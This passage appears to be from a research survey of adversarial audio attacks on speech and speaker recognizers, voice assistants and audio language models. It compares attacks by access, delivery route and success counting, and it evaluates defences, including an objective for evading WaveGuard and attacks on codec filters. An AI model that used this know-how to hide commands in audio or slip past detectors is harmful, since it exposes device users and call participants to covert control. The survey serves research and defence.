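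Making an attack survive a codec also makes it audible, because the perturbation has to be at the frequencies people hear best. Halving the limit $\varepsilon$ improved the sound but cut success on uncompressed speech from 88% to 58% on Qwen2-Audio and from 82% to 30% on Qwen2.5-Omni. For the copyright clips, the perturbation was on average about as powerful as the music. The team reports computed quality scores but no listening test.

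Clips made for one model didn't work on the other two. The scenario is a phone call to a bank's automated agent, but the team tested only files that it had compressed and decompressed itself, without packet loss or G.711, the standard telephone codec.

### How calls compare with files and open air

Lan and colleagues rank a phone call as harder for an attacker than playback in a room. TAINT's results suggest the opposite for attacks that aim for a chosen sentence over a good internet connection. All its clips worked when the call ended in a transcription service, while the first play through a loudspeaker only half a metre away worked in 77% of attempts on the three assistants. Reaching an assistant through someone else's call is the hardest case, because the sound has to survive both the call and the room.

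Lan and colleagues' ranking of mobile calls could still be right. A mobile call carries a narrower range of frequencies than a video call, and neither TAINT nor the attack on audio language models has been shown to get a sentence of the attacker's choice through one.

For a caller who only wants to make a transcript wrong, attacking over a phone line may be hardly harder than attacking with an audio file, because any extra errors the network causes also count as success. The person at the other end must still understand the caller, which limits how much the attack can distort the speech. Evading speaker identification should be similar, but Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested that only with files and expected it to survive a call.

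## How do the published attacks compare side by side?

The table below compares fifteen attacks in order of first release. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can run it privately any number of times, so the white-box rows have a dash under queries.

The route column separates files, simulated rooms and phone calls from two kinds of loudspeaker test. In a re-recorded test, a loudspeaker plays the clip, a phone or microphone records it, and the researchers submit the recording as a file. In a live test, a working product picks up the clip through its own microphone.

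| Attack | Target system | Attacker's knowledge | Wanted output | Sound crafted | Carrier | Route tested | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini, 2017 | Recognizer modelled on DeepSpeech 2 | White-box | Any wrong transcript | Perturbation for one clip | Speech | File; a few clips live on a phone | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | DeepSpeech | White-box | Chosen sentence, or silence | Perturbation for one clip | Speech, music | File | – |
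| CommanderSong, 2018 | Kaldi; iFlytek by transfer | White-box | Chosen command | Perturbation for one song | Songs | File; re-recorded; live phone app | – |
| Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust*, 2018 | DeepSpeech | White-box | Chosen short phrase | Perturbation for one clip | Music | Re-recorded | – |
| Qin and colleagues' *Imperceptible*, 2019 | Lingvo | White-box | Chosen sentence | Perturbation for one clip | Speech | File; simulated rooms | – |
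| Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical*, 2019 | Ten speech recognizers, two speaker services | Black-box, text or name | The command or speaker already in the recording | Distorted recording | None | File; re-recorded | Under 10 |
| Kenansville, 2019 | Five speech recognizers, one speaker service | Black-box, text or name | Any wrong transcript or name | Recording without its weakest parts | Speech | File; mobile call | Up to 15 |
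| FakeBob, 2019 | Kaldi speaker systems, Talentedsoft; Azure by transfer | Black-box, scores | Chosen speaker, or any enrolled one | Perturbation for one clip | Speech | File; re-recorded | About 1,900 to 6,200 per clip |
| Li and colleagues' *Practical*, 2020 | x-vectors speaker recognizer | White-box | Wrong speaker, or a chosen one | Perturbation for one clip | Speech | File; over the air | – |
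| Metamorph, 2020 | DeepSpeech | White-box | Chosen short phrase | Perturbation for one clip | Speech, music | Re-recorded | – |
| Devil's Whisper, 2020 | Four transcription services, four assistants | Black-box, text and confidence | Chosen command | Perturbation for one song | Songs | File; live devices | About 1,500 per ten commands |
| AdvPulse, 2020 | x-vectors; ten-command classifier | White-box | Chosen speaker or command | Half-second pulse that works on unheard clips | Someone else's speech | File; re-recorded, beside recorded and live speech | – |
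| Occam, 2021 | Five transcription services, three speaker services | Black-box, text or name | Chosen command or speaker | Perturbation for one clip | Songs, speech | File | About 10,000 to 30,000 per clip |
| NI-Occam, 2021 | Five voice assistants | No access; built on Kaldi | Chosen command | Altered song | Songs | Live devices | None |
| Liao and colleagues' vocoder attack, 2026 | Whisper-small | White-box | Any wrong transcript | Whole recording, regenerated | Speech | File; re-recorded | – |

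The two papers with *Practical* in their titles describe very different attacks. Abdullah and colleagues distort a spoken command until people can't understand it, and they don't use the model's weights. Li and colleagues use a speaker recognizer's weights to compute a perturbation that changes which speaker the system identifies.

### Patterns in the table

Eleven of the fifteen teams reported results with a loudspeaker, but only four played their sounds to a working product. Houdini tested a few clips on a phone, CommanderSong used iFlytek's phone app, and Devil's Whisper and NI-Occam used voice assistants.

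A re-recorded test covers the room, the equipment and the transcription, but skips the other steps a voice assistant takes. According to *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an assistant stays dormant until it hears a wake word, may check who is speaking, transcribes the command, and then works out what to do.

CommanderSong tested its attack on software that transcribes speech, not on devices that obey commands. All twelve of its commands began with "Okay Google" or "Echo", but Kaldi only had to transcribe those words, with no wake-word detector to trigger. The iFlytek app used in the live test is a voice keyboard, so a successful "open the door" appeared as text on the phone's screen.

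Every attack that worked without the model's weights also succeeded against at least one commercial system. Of the nine white-box attacks, only Houdini and CommanderSong did, and both relied on transfer in small tests. This is partly because companies keep their weights secret, and a white-box attack needs an open model. As a result, the attacks that assume the most access to the model often have the weakest evidence about commercial products.

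Among the attacks that query their target, the number of queries depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical* and Kenansville need the fewest. Both alter the original recording with simple signal processing, and neither has to search for an unrelated output. FakeBob and Occam do, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much access to scores reduces the number of queries. FakeBob used the target's scores and needed about 1,900 to 6,200 queries to imitate a speaker, while Occam used only the decision and needed about 10,000. The target systems differed, so the ratio of roughly two to five is only an indication.

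The choice of carrier audio depends on the attacker's goal. Attackers who want a device to act mostly use songs, because a song can cover an added command and nobody needs to understand the lyrics. Those who want to garble a transcript or change the apparent speaker use speech, because a listener still has to hear a person talking normally.

Only AdvPulse's pulse works on recordings that the attacker has never heard. An attacker needs that property to interfere with live speech, but not to play a song prepared in advance, because then the attacker controls the whole sound and can play it again on other devices. However, AdvPulse required the model's weights and chose among only ten answers. No attack in the table combines a closed product, a chosen sentence and speech that the attacker hasn't heard. PhantomSound, which isn't in the table, came closest by playing sounds over a person's repeated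 command, but any wrong transcript counted as a success in that test.

The only attack in the table tested over a phone call is limited to causing wrong transcripts. TAINT has sent chosen commands through video calls, but no attack in the table has sent one through a mobile network.

### Where the published tables disagree

Surveys and papers on new attacks often include a comparison table like the one above, but these tables contradict each other on several well-known attacks. The original papers resolve the disagreements below.

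| Attack | Conflicting descriptions | What the original paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Digital, according to Zheng and colleagues; over-the-line and over-the-air in Abdullah and colleagues' survey | Files, re-recorded playback and a live phone app |
| Qin and colleagues | Over-the-line only in the table of Abdullah and colleagues' survey; over-the-air in its text | Files and simulated rooms |
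| Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical* | Black-box in the later survey by some of the same researchers; white-box in the Metamorph team's table | Black-box |
| Devil's Whisper | Uses only the label in Abdullah and colleagues' survey; uses a confidence score according to Zheng and colleagues | Uses the text and the confidence score |
| Houdini | Targeted in Abdullah and colleagues' survey; untargeted in Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey | Tried both; untargeted attacks worked much better |
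| Kenansville | No-box with 15 queries in Abdullah and colleagues' survey | Black-box on one recognizer, then transfer to others |

### Digital, physical and the cases between them

Zheng and colleagues label CommanderSong digital and give it a success rate of 100%. The row accurately reports Yuan and colleagues' file tests but leaves out their playback tests. Because Zheng and colleagues list digital and physical versions of Devil's Whisper separately, each with its own success rate, a reader who compares the two entries would conclude that CommanderSong was never tested through the air.

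The attack by Qin and colleagues has been labeled in even more ways. Abdullah and colleagues' survey lists it as over-the-line in a table but describes it in the text as one of the few clean-sounding attacks that work over the air. The 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues lists it as physical, and the Devil's Whisper paper describes it as a real-world attack on Lingvo. Qin and colleagues wrote that they hadn't fully achieved playback through a loudspeaker but "do succeed at simulated environments". The Metamorph team's table correctly lists it as "simulated".

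The labels "digital" and "physical" don't clearly cover tests in a simulated room or over a phone call. Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey defines a physical attack as one that broadcasts a signal over the air to the device's sensor. Its list of physical attacks includes an untargeted one on the preprocessing stage, which appears to be Kenansville, but the Kenansville team tested their attack on files and over a mobile call.

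*Safety in Embodied AI*, the 2026 survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, still uses the same two labels. In its table of attacks on cameras, 4 of the 14 "physical" attacks list only a driving simulator or a game engine as their test setting. An attack labelled "physical" may therefore have been tested in simulation alone, and only the experiment's description shows whether the researchers used real equipment.

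"Over-the-line" can also confuse readers because two papers define it differently. Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical* paper uses it for audio that reaches the model directly as a file, while Wang and colleagues use it for audio sent through telephone lines or an online meeting. A file is the easiest route for a faint perturbation and a phone call is one of the harder ones, so a reader who applies one paper's definition to the other would seriously misjudge the attack.

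Abdullah and colleagues' survey classifies Light Commands as over-the-air, but it defines over-the-air attacks as those that play audio through a loudspeaker, and Light Commands uses a laser. The survey's "over-others" category would fit better.

### What counts as knowledge

The Metamorph team lists Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical* as a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, probably because anyone can download DeepSpeech. But Abdullah and colleagues wrote that "we treat all models, even if publicly available, as black boxes", and their distortions don't require the model's weights. The classification should depend on whether an attack uses the weights, because one that doesn't can run unchanged against a closed model, as this attack did on services from Google and IBM.

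That row also makes the attack look narrower and more reliable than it was, because the team chose to include only DeepSpeech. The row lists 15 successes in 15 plays on that recognizer, but Abdullah and colleagues tested seven recognizers through a loudspeaker.

Abdullah and colleagues' survey labels Taori and colleagues' attack grey-box in a table and in one passage, but lists it among black-box attacks in another. Zheng and colleagues call it black-box. The attack uses DeepSpeech's scores for each letter but none of its weights. The survey already records access to those scores in a separate column for the model's output, so also calling the attack grey-box because of them counts the same advantage twice.

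The survey's row for Kenansville combines entries for two different systems. The attacker uses up to 15 queries to tune a clip on one recognizer, whose label is visible, and hopes that the clip also fools a wiretap's recognizer, which the attacker can't access. The row therefore lists 15 queries and a visible label alongside "no-box" knowledge, the setting in which the attacker can't see any output. It doesn't show the transfer between recognizers, whose chance of success depended heavily on the pair.

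The disagreement over Devil's Whisper arises because Abdullah and colleagues' survey has only two categories of output, the final label or a probability for every possible label, and a commercial service that returns one transcript with one confidence value fits neither exactly. Devil's Whisper uses both the transcript and the confidence value, and it uses the confidence value to decide which recordings are good enough to train its substitute model.

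The filter can't run on a service that returns only text, which matters to anyone choosing a defence or repeating the attack. Readers who see only "label" in a table could assume that the attack would work the same way on such a service.

### The same heading over different columns

The heading "attack type" means different things in different comparison tables. Zheng and colleagues use it to distinguish digital attacks from physical ones. Abdullah and colleagues' survey uses it for the way the attacker finds the sound. "Direct" attacks compute gradients from the model's weights, "indirect" attacks estimate them from queries, and "signal processing" attacks exploit feature extraction. CommanderSong is therefore "digital" in one table and "direct" in the other, without contradiction.

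"Knowledge" also has two meanings. Abdullah and colleagues' survey uses it for how much of the recognizer the attacker knows, from white-box to no-box. Zheng and colleagues use it for the information that guides the search, such as a gradient, a prediction score or a confidence score, and classify white-box and black-box separately under "threat scenario".

The word "target" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. In Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey, it means the part of the recognizer that the attack exploits, such as the microphone, the preprocessing or the acoustic model, which matches sounds to speech units. Wang and colleagues use "target model" for the product or network under attack. Their "carrier" column lists the sound that the attacker plays, with entries such as "synthesized voice" and "perturbation", but not whether a song or speech hides it.

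Wang and colleagues' table lists FakeBob's method as transferability and its target as Azure, which is correct for one experiment. In that experiment, only 26% of FakeBob's clips passed as the chosen speaker on Azure's open-set identification. The 99% success rate in FakeBob's abstract came from querying systems that return scores, so it greatly overstates how well the attack works against Azure.

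An attack's absence from a survey's table is not evidence of whether it works. Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey leaves out attacks on speaker verification because that is a different task. Abdullah and colleagues' survey includes them but has no row for Metamorph, FakeBob or AdvPulse.

### Queries, hours and decibels

Abdullah and colleagues' survey and Zheng and colleagues' table both list 1,000 queries for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Zheng and colleagues also list about 100 for CommanderSong. Neither attack needs to send anything to a remote system while building a clip, so these numbers presumably count runs of the attacker's own copy of the model, which are free and which nobody else can see. The same column lists 300,000 queries for Taori and colleagues' attack. A provider would see each of those queries and might charge for it.

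The query counts also use different units. Devil's Whisper's 1,500 queries cover ten commands, while Occam's 30,000 produce one clip, so Occam needs about 200 times as many queries per command. The gap is somewhat smaller after adding the queries Devil's Whisper needs to test finished songs.

Abdullah and colleagues' survey also has a "time" column that mixes three different quantities. The 4.6 hours for Devil's Whisper is the length of the audio used to train its substitute model, and collecting that audio and training on it took different amounts of time. The 18 hours for Yakura and Sakuma's attack matches the time they spent playing candidate clips through a loudspeaker, excluding the time to make them. The "seconds" for Kenansville is the time it takes to produce a clip.

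Decibels are the least reliable numbers to compare. Chen and colleagues' 2021 survey lists −15 to −45 for Carlini and Wagner in its SNR column, but these are the perturbation's peak levels, so −45 is the quietest result. Read as SNRs, they would make the perturbation between about 30 and 30,000 times as powerful as the speech.

The same column gives Yakura and Sakuma's attack a range of 0.2 to 14.6 dB, but the upper figure comes from a clip that worked in at least half of its plays. For clips that worked in every play, the range was 0.2 to 13.4 dB. The survey also contains a small copying error for CommanderSong's playback clips, giving 1.3 to 1.5 dB where Yuan and colleagues reported 1.3 and 1.7 dB for their two commands.

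Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. Metamorph compares sound quality by mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how much the features of two clips differ on a scale modelled on hearing, with lower values being better. CommanderSong scores 22.3 and Yakura and Sakuma's attack 25.1, so CommanderSong looks closer to the original by this measure. By SNR, most of Yakura and Sakuma's clips were closer, since five of the six that always worked had an SNR of at least 2.6 dB and CommanderSong's had at most 1.7 dB. The two measures weigh changes differently, and neither replaces a listening test with both sets of clips.

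### Ticks, question marks and transfer

A tick in the survey's tables may stand for something that nobody tested. Abdullah and colleagues emailed the researchers behind each attack and recorded their answers, with separate marks for untested cases where the researchers believed the attack would work, believed it wouldn't, or weren't sure. Where researchers didn't reply, the survey writers entered their own belief that the attack wouldn't work.

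These answers are useful, but they are predictions. Cisse and colleagues ran a small test of whether Houdini transfers by trying some of their clips on Google Voice, yet the survey's mark under transferability means that they hadn't tested it and expected it to fail.

The question marks in the survey's table also need checking. According to the caption, a question mark means that the information is missing from the original paper. The table has question marks for the time taken by CommanderSong and by Carlini and Wagner's attack, but both times were published. Yuan and colleagues reported that their CommanderSong songs took between one and two hours to make, and Carlini and Wagner reported about an hour per clip.

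The survey's website has an updated version of the tables, but its caption for the table of defences reverses the meanings of the symbols. In the paper, a tick means that a defence will work, and a cross means that it doesn't work or that nobody has shown that it does. Anyone who takes the website's caption literally would mistake the weak defences for strong ones.

The surveys differ most in substance on transferability. In their survey's text, Abdullah and colleagues call CommanderSong the only optimization attack that had shown transfer, and only to a limited extent, but their table also marks Devil's Whisper as transferable. Their experiments found almost no transfer of chosen sentences between copies of DeepSpeech.

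Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2021 survey, reporting that examples built with gradients on DeepSpeech also fooled commercial recognizers such as Microsoft's. They released the audio as evidence. They think earlier examples failed to transfer because those examples contained only weak traces of the target phrase. If so, both groups' experiments can be right, because they used different kinds of example. NI-Occam and the later attack by Fang and colleagues support that explanation, since both put the sound of a real command into a song. The transferability entry therefore needs the target phrase and the method beside the "yes" or "no".

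Descriptions of competing attacks need the same care, because researchers introducing a new attack have a reason to stress the limits of older ones and may describe an early version that the original team had already improved. Abdullah and colleagues, for example, wrote in *Practical* that CommanderSong assumes access to the attacker's loudspeaker and the victim's hardware. That was true only of Yuan and colleagues' first noise model. They replaced it with random noise before playing the songs through three loudspeakers and trying the iFlytek app on four models of phone.

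Carlini and Wagner's row is a good test of an unfamiliar table, because their paper is explicit about most of what the columns cover. The row should list the attack as white-box, aimed at a chosen sentence and tested only on audio files. Any query count should come with an explanation that the attacker ran the model privately, and a negative decibel figure should not appear in a column of SNRs. If the row is wrong, the reader should look up the original paper for every other row that matters. If it is right, the rows most likely to need checking are those for attacks with several experiments, such as CommanderSong, FakeBob and Devil's Whisper. For each of these, the reader should check that the success rate, attacker's knowledge, delivery route and query count all come from the same experiment.

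## How good is the evidence that they work in real rooms?

Most teams that played an attack through a loudspeaker counted successes in their own way, used few clips, and tested in one or two rooms. This makes it hard to compare the published success rates or apply them to an ordinary living room.

### How the counting rule changes a success rate

Suppose an altered song hides the command "unlock the front door", and a device transcribes the command correctly in 30% of plays and gets exactly one letter wrong in the rest. If the plays are independent, the song would score very differently under the rules that different teams used.

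| Rule | Attack that used it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plays with the whole command right | Metamorph, PhantomSound | 30% |
| Command works at least once in three plays | NI-Occam | 66% |
| Command works at least twice in 30 plays | Devil's Whisper | over 99% |
| Share of words right | CommanderSong | 83% |
| Share of characters right | Metamorph, as a second measure | 97% |

The second and third rows show the share of commands like this one that would count as successes. A team using word error rate against the attacker's phrase would report 17.5%.

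Plays in one room aren't truly independent, so the rates in the first three rows would be closer together in practice. Converting one of these rates into another requires a record of the individual plays. The first rule comes closest to what an attacker with only one try would experience.

### What a perfect score on a few clips shows

DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of the clips that Abdullah and colleagues played to it in the *Practical* paper. An attack that works only 78% of the time would still produce 15 successes in a row about once in 40 tests. By the usual statistical convention, a 95% interval, the lowest true rate compatible with the result is

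$$p = 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.78$$

The same formula gives a lower limit of 69% for ten successes in ten attempts and 40% for four in four, which was the *Practical* paper's over-the-air result on Google's and Bing's services. For 100 successes in 100 attempts, the lower limit is 96%.

Playing the same clip many times gives less evidence about new clips than the total number of plays suggests. Metamorph tested 20 clips, playing each one 100 times at every location. Suppose 18 of the clips always worked and two never did. The score at that location would be 1,800 out of 2,000, and treating every play as a separate test would give a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But for someone making a new clip, the relevant result is 18 clips out of 20, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

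Physical tests stay small partly because the audio has to be played in real time. Yakura and Sakuma's playback took 18 hours for each pairing of clip and phrase, or about 13 seconds per play.

### Why the loudness figures don't line up

Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB is a ratio of peak levels, while an SNR is a ratio of average power. Speech has high peaks and long quiet stretches, so its average level is far below its peak, while a perturbation's level is often much more even.

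Suppose a recording peaks at 1 and has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1. A perturbation at −31 dB peaks at 0.028. If its samples are spread evenly between −0.028 and 0.028, its average amplitude is 0.016 and the SNR is about 16 dB. If every sample sits at one of the two limits, the SNR is 11 dB. The same −31 dB can correspond to different SNRs, so converting between the two measures requires the clip itself.

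Neither figure measures how loud the perturbation is in the room. A song played at 70 dB SPL with an SNR of 10 dB contains a perturbation at about 60 dB SPL, the level at which Li and colleagues played speech in their AdvPulse tests. The song masks some of the perturbation, but turning up the volume to help the attack also makes the perturbation louder.

Perceived loudness also changes more slowly than these numbers suggest. According to Abdullah and colleagues' survey, a sound needs eight times the intensity, or about 9 dB more, to seem twice as loud. Carlini and Wagner's improvement from −31 to −38 dB cut the perturbation's power by a factor of five, so the noise heard on its own would still sound more than half as loud. Abdullah and colleagues found no good measure of audibility in this field. Telephone-quality scores measure faults such as jitter and lost packets, which these attacks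 don't cause, and most listening tests ignore the listener's age, first language, hearing and surroundings. They suggest building a measure from models of hearing that include masking.

### What the loudspeaker tests included

The tests that varied volume and noise most carefully mostly did not involve a working product. The table shows four of them.

| Attack | What received the sound | Playback level | Background noise |
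|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob | A phone recording, passed to a recognizer | 65 dB | White noise from 45 to 75 dB, plus bus, restaurant and music recordings |
| Metamorph | A phone recording, passed to DeepSpeech | 75 dB, with quieter tests down to 45 dB | 35 to 50 dB |
| AdvPulse | A recording, passed to an open model | 50 to 60 dB for the pulse | 36 to 65 dB |
| Devil's Whisper | Voice assistants, and a phone recording for IBM | 65 to 75 dB | About 50 dB |

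Only *Devil's Whisper* reports success on real assistants at a stated volume and noise level. Its songs were somewhat louder than AdvPulse's 60 dB speech, but that is a plausible volume for music someone is listening to. However, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) notes that volume, distance and loudspeaker brand could each make the attack fail, as *Devil's Whisper* itself had acknowledged. NI-Occam and the attack by Fang and colleagues also worked on real assistants, but in quiet rooms and from 10 to 15 centimetres away.

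Re-recorded tests such as CommanderSong's also leave out the wake-word detector. An attacker who plays a sound over someone's own command, as in PhantomSound, can rely on that person to wake the device. A song playing in an empty room has to wake the device and then give the command, so the most informative test on an assistant would count only plays in which the song did both.

A control that plays unaltered audio matters most for attacks that aim for any wrong transcript. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a test in which ordinary clips were played to a microphone 10 centimetres away in a furnished home and recorded 20 times each. DeepSpeech generally failed to transcribe them, so a wrong transcript of an altered clip in that room would not have been evidence that the attack worked. Liao and colleagues' 2026 test avoids this problem because their recognizer transcribed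 unaltered speech well when it was played in the same way as the altered speech.

Targeted tests need a different control because a recognizer is much less likely to output the attacker's chosen sentence by accident. The control is a plain spoken command mixed into the same song at a similar level, and both NI-Occam and Devil's Whisper include it.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* includes a 2025 test of attacks meant to stop Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri from transcribing speech correctly, using a laptop's loudspeakers and two phones. Some clips made with competing methods produced no output, and the researchers attributed most of these cases to noise so heavy that the assistant could not detect a voice. Drowning out the speaker is a different effect from altering the transcript while people can still follow the words. The test used only ten clips per method.

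### How long the attacks take to prepare

Preparation times for attacks that worked through a loudspeaker range from less than a second to most of a day.

| Attack | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues' *Practical* | Under a second | Making one distorted clip |
| Liao and colleagues' vocoder attack | 10 seconds | Making one clip |
| Fang and colleagues | 10 minutes | One full run on a graphics card |
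| CommanderSong | 1 to 2 hours | Making one song |
| Metamorph | 5 to 7 hours | Making one six-second clip |
| Protopopov | 11.5 hours | Making one clip with every step included |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Over 18 hours | Playing candidate clips, after making them |

The fast methods either don't let the attacker choose the words or start from a recording or synthesized version of the command. The slow ones push a recognizer toward a phrase that the original sound doesn't contain. Abdullah and colleagues' survey lists an even longer time, 32 hours, for the black-box version of Hidden Voice Commands, but it gives times for only 5 of the 18 attacks it covers.

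A long preparation time does little to protect a device whose recognizer stays the same, because the attacker can replay a finished song indefinitely. It gives more protection when the vendor updates the recognizer and the attacker has to start again.

### Who has repeated the experiments

Hussain and colleagues' *WaveGuard* is the clearest independent repeat of earlier attacks. To test a defence, the team rebuilt several attacks on 100 Common Voice clips. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked every time, as in the original paper. Qin and colleagues' attack for simulated rooms worked on 47 clips, close to the roughly 50% they had reported for their version with masking. Both repeats used audio files rather than sound played through the air, so they support the original results but add no evidence about real rooms.

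Other reruns come from teams proposing a rival attack and tend to produce lower figures, such as the 54% that Zheng and colleagues got for Devil's Whisper. A team with a new attack has little reason to tune an old one, while a team testing a defence needs strong attacks. Fang and colleagues' rerun of NI-Occam roughly matched the original but was not independent of it. Nobody outside the original teams appears to have repeated any of these loudspeaker tests on the same target.

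Every result in these comparisons comes from researchers who built the attack and ran it themselves. The success rates indicate what people with their skills and equipment could do, but not how often criminals try these attacks.

### The largest playback test

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* presents the largest collection of played attacks, a speaker verification dataset called AdvSV 2.0 with 629,735 attack clips lasting 800 hours. It uses four neural recognizers, three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300, and three phones costing about $310 to $900. The dataset has far fewer independent examples than the total suggests, because 45,352 of the clips are unplayed files (exactly 5,669 speakers times eight attack settings) and most of the rest are recordings of such clips made with nine pairings of loudspeaker and phone.

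The table shows the results for two of the recognizers, ECAPA-TDNN, which computes MFCCs, and RawNet3, which learns its own features from the waveform. The last column is for attacks that use a neural network to predict how a clip will sound after playback, so the attacker can account for playback during the search.

| Target | Models used to build the attack | Played as files | Through a loudspeaker | With the playback simulator |
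|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | The target itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Three other recognizers | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| RawNet3 | The target itself | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet3 | Three other recognizers | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

The study attributes RawNet3's large drop to its learned features, which playback distorts more than it distorts MFCCs. The search also stopped as soon as a clip passed the threshold, without the safety margin that FakeBob used, so some clips may have been too weak to survive playback.

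This is strong evidence that perturbations can survive loudspeakers and phone microphones, including cheap ones. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary rooms, because all the playback was in a soundproof studio from 30 centimetres away. The simulator also imitates particular pairings of loudspeaker and phone, so its gains apply to an attacker who knows the equipment.

### Comparing transcripts before and after a change

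*WaveGuard* relies on the fragility of adversarial examples. The defence transcribes the input $x$, applies a transformation $g$ that barely affects ordinary speech, and transcribes the result. It flags the input if the two transcripts differ too much:

$$\text{CER}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > \eta$$

CER, the character error rate, is the number of character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The constant $\eta$ is a threshold. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered clip as "browse to evil dot com", but after a transformation it produced almost exactly the speaker's real words, "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about".

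Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples, and weakening the highest and lowest frequencies. The fourth computes a mel spectrogram, which discards phase, then rebuilds the waveform by estimating the missing phase. The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), treats the vocal tract as a filter in which each sample depends on earlier ones:

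$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

It keeps the weights $a_k$, which describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise.

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a perturbation that produces the target phrase $t$ both before and after the transformation:

$$\min_\delta \; c\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \ell\big(f(x+\delta), t\big) + \ell\big(f(g(x+\delta)), t\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

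The table gives the share of clips, altered and unaltered, that the detector classified correctly. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The targeted attacks are Carlini and Wagner's and the two by Qin and colleagues. In the fourth column, the informed attacker's perturbation is limited to 1.5% of the largest possible amplitude. The last column gives the perturbation's peak, relative to the speech, when the defence failed.

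| Transformation | Targeted attacks, unaware of the defence | Universal attack, unaware of the defence | Informed attacker, limited | Peak when the defence failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 88% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| Rounding | 95–99% | 88% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| Frequency filter | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 95.5% | −15.1 dB |
| LPC | 100% | 83% | 86% | −16.7 dB |

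Without any defence, the attack needed a peak of −45.3 dB, and an informed attacker needed only about 1 dB more to get past the frequency filter. To defeat the mel spectrogram defence, the perturbation's peak amplitude had to be about 30 times higher than with no defence, which people would easily hear. The universal attack was harder to detect because it only garbles the transcript, so the transcripts before and after the transformation differ less.

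The test compared 100 altered clips with their originals, all supplied as files. In a real room, echoes and noise might make the transcripts of genuine speech unstable too, which would cause false alarms. The defence could also miss attacks that contain the sound of a real command. Fang and colleagues' clips still worked after smoothing, so the transcripts before and after smoothing would contain the same command. Abdullah and colleagues' scrambled commands depend on much the same information that a mel spectrogram keeps, so they would probably survive conversion to one.

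An earlier detector compared the transcript of the first part of a clip with the matching part of the full transcript. Hussain and colleagues report that later researchers fooled it every time with an attack designed to evade it.

### Using a neural codec as a filter

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests whether compressing and decompressing audio with a neural codec removes a perturbation. The codec describes sound using entries from a series of codebooks, each of which stores what the previous ones missed, so using fewer codebooks discards more detail.

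The team first attacked the recognizers without accounting for the codec, limiting the perturbation to 0.1% of the largest amplitude. The goal was only to ruin the transcript. The table gives word error rates on 1,000 LibriSpeech clips.

| Input to the recognizer | Whisper base | Wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech, no filter | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked speech, no filter | 38.5% | 10.1% |
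| Attacked speech after MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked speech after Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked speech after EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attacked speech after DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attacked speech after Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The three neural codecs (last three rows) removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus, at similarly low bit rates, helped Whisper but hurt wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did.

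Prescott and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the codec. Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no usable gradient, so they first used the same shortcut as Roh and colleagues, which treats the codec as if it changed nothing. With that shortcut, and a perturbation five times larger, Whisper's word error rate was still only about 7% with each neural codec. But the search had made little progress, so the low rate mostly reflected a weak attack. Their stronger version replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them. For a sound fragment $r$ and entries $e_j$, the weights are

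$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert r - e_j\rVert^2 / \tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(-\lVert r - e_i\rVert^2 / \tau\big)}$$

As $\tau$ falls, almost all the weight goes to the nearest entry, so the average approaches what the real codec does. This attack raised error rates substantially when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of the moderate settings, which had looked best. A codec therefore helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but tests with the usual shortcut can exaggerate how much it helps against one who does expect it. The results cover only untargeted attacks on files.

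### A detector that learns only from genuine speech

The 2025 AdvSV study also includes a detector. It trains only on genuine recordings, because nobody can list every possible perturbation in advance. A network turns each recording $x_i$ into a point $\phi(x_i)$, and training looks for the smallest sphere, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that contains most of the points:

$$\min_{R,\,c} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{0,\; \lVert \phi(x_i) - c\rVert^2 - R^2\big\}$$

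The detector flags any recording that falls outside the sphere. The first version, trained on audiobooks, flagged 8% of genuine audiobook speech but 65.7% of genuine YouTube speech. The final version uses separate spheres for different layers of wav2vec 2.0 and aligns the two speech collections during training. Its equal error rate on the whole test was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier detector. It still flagged 19.9% of the genuine YouTube speech and 2.6% of the genuine audiobook speech.

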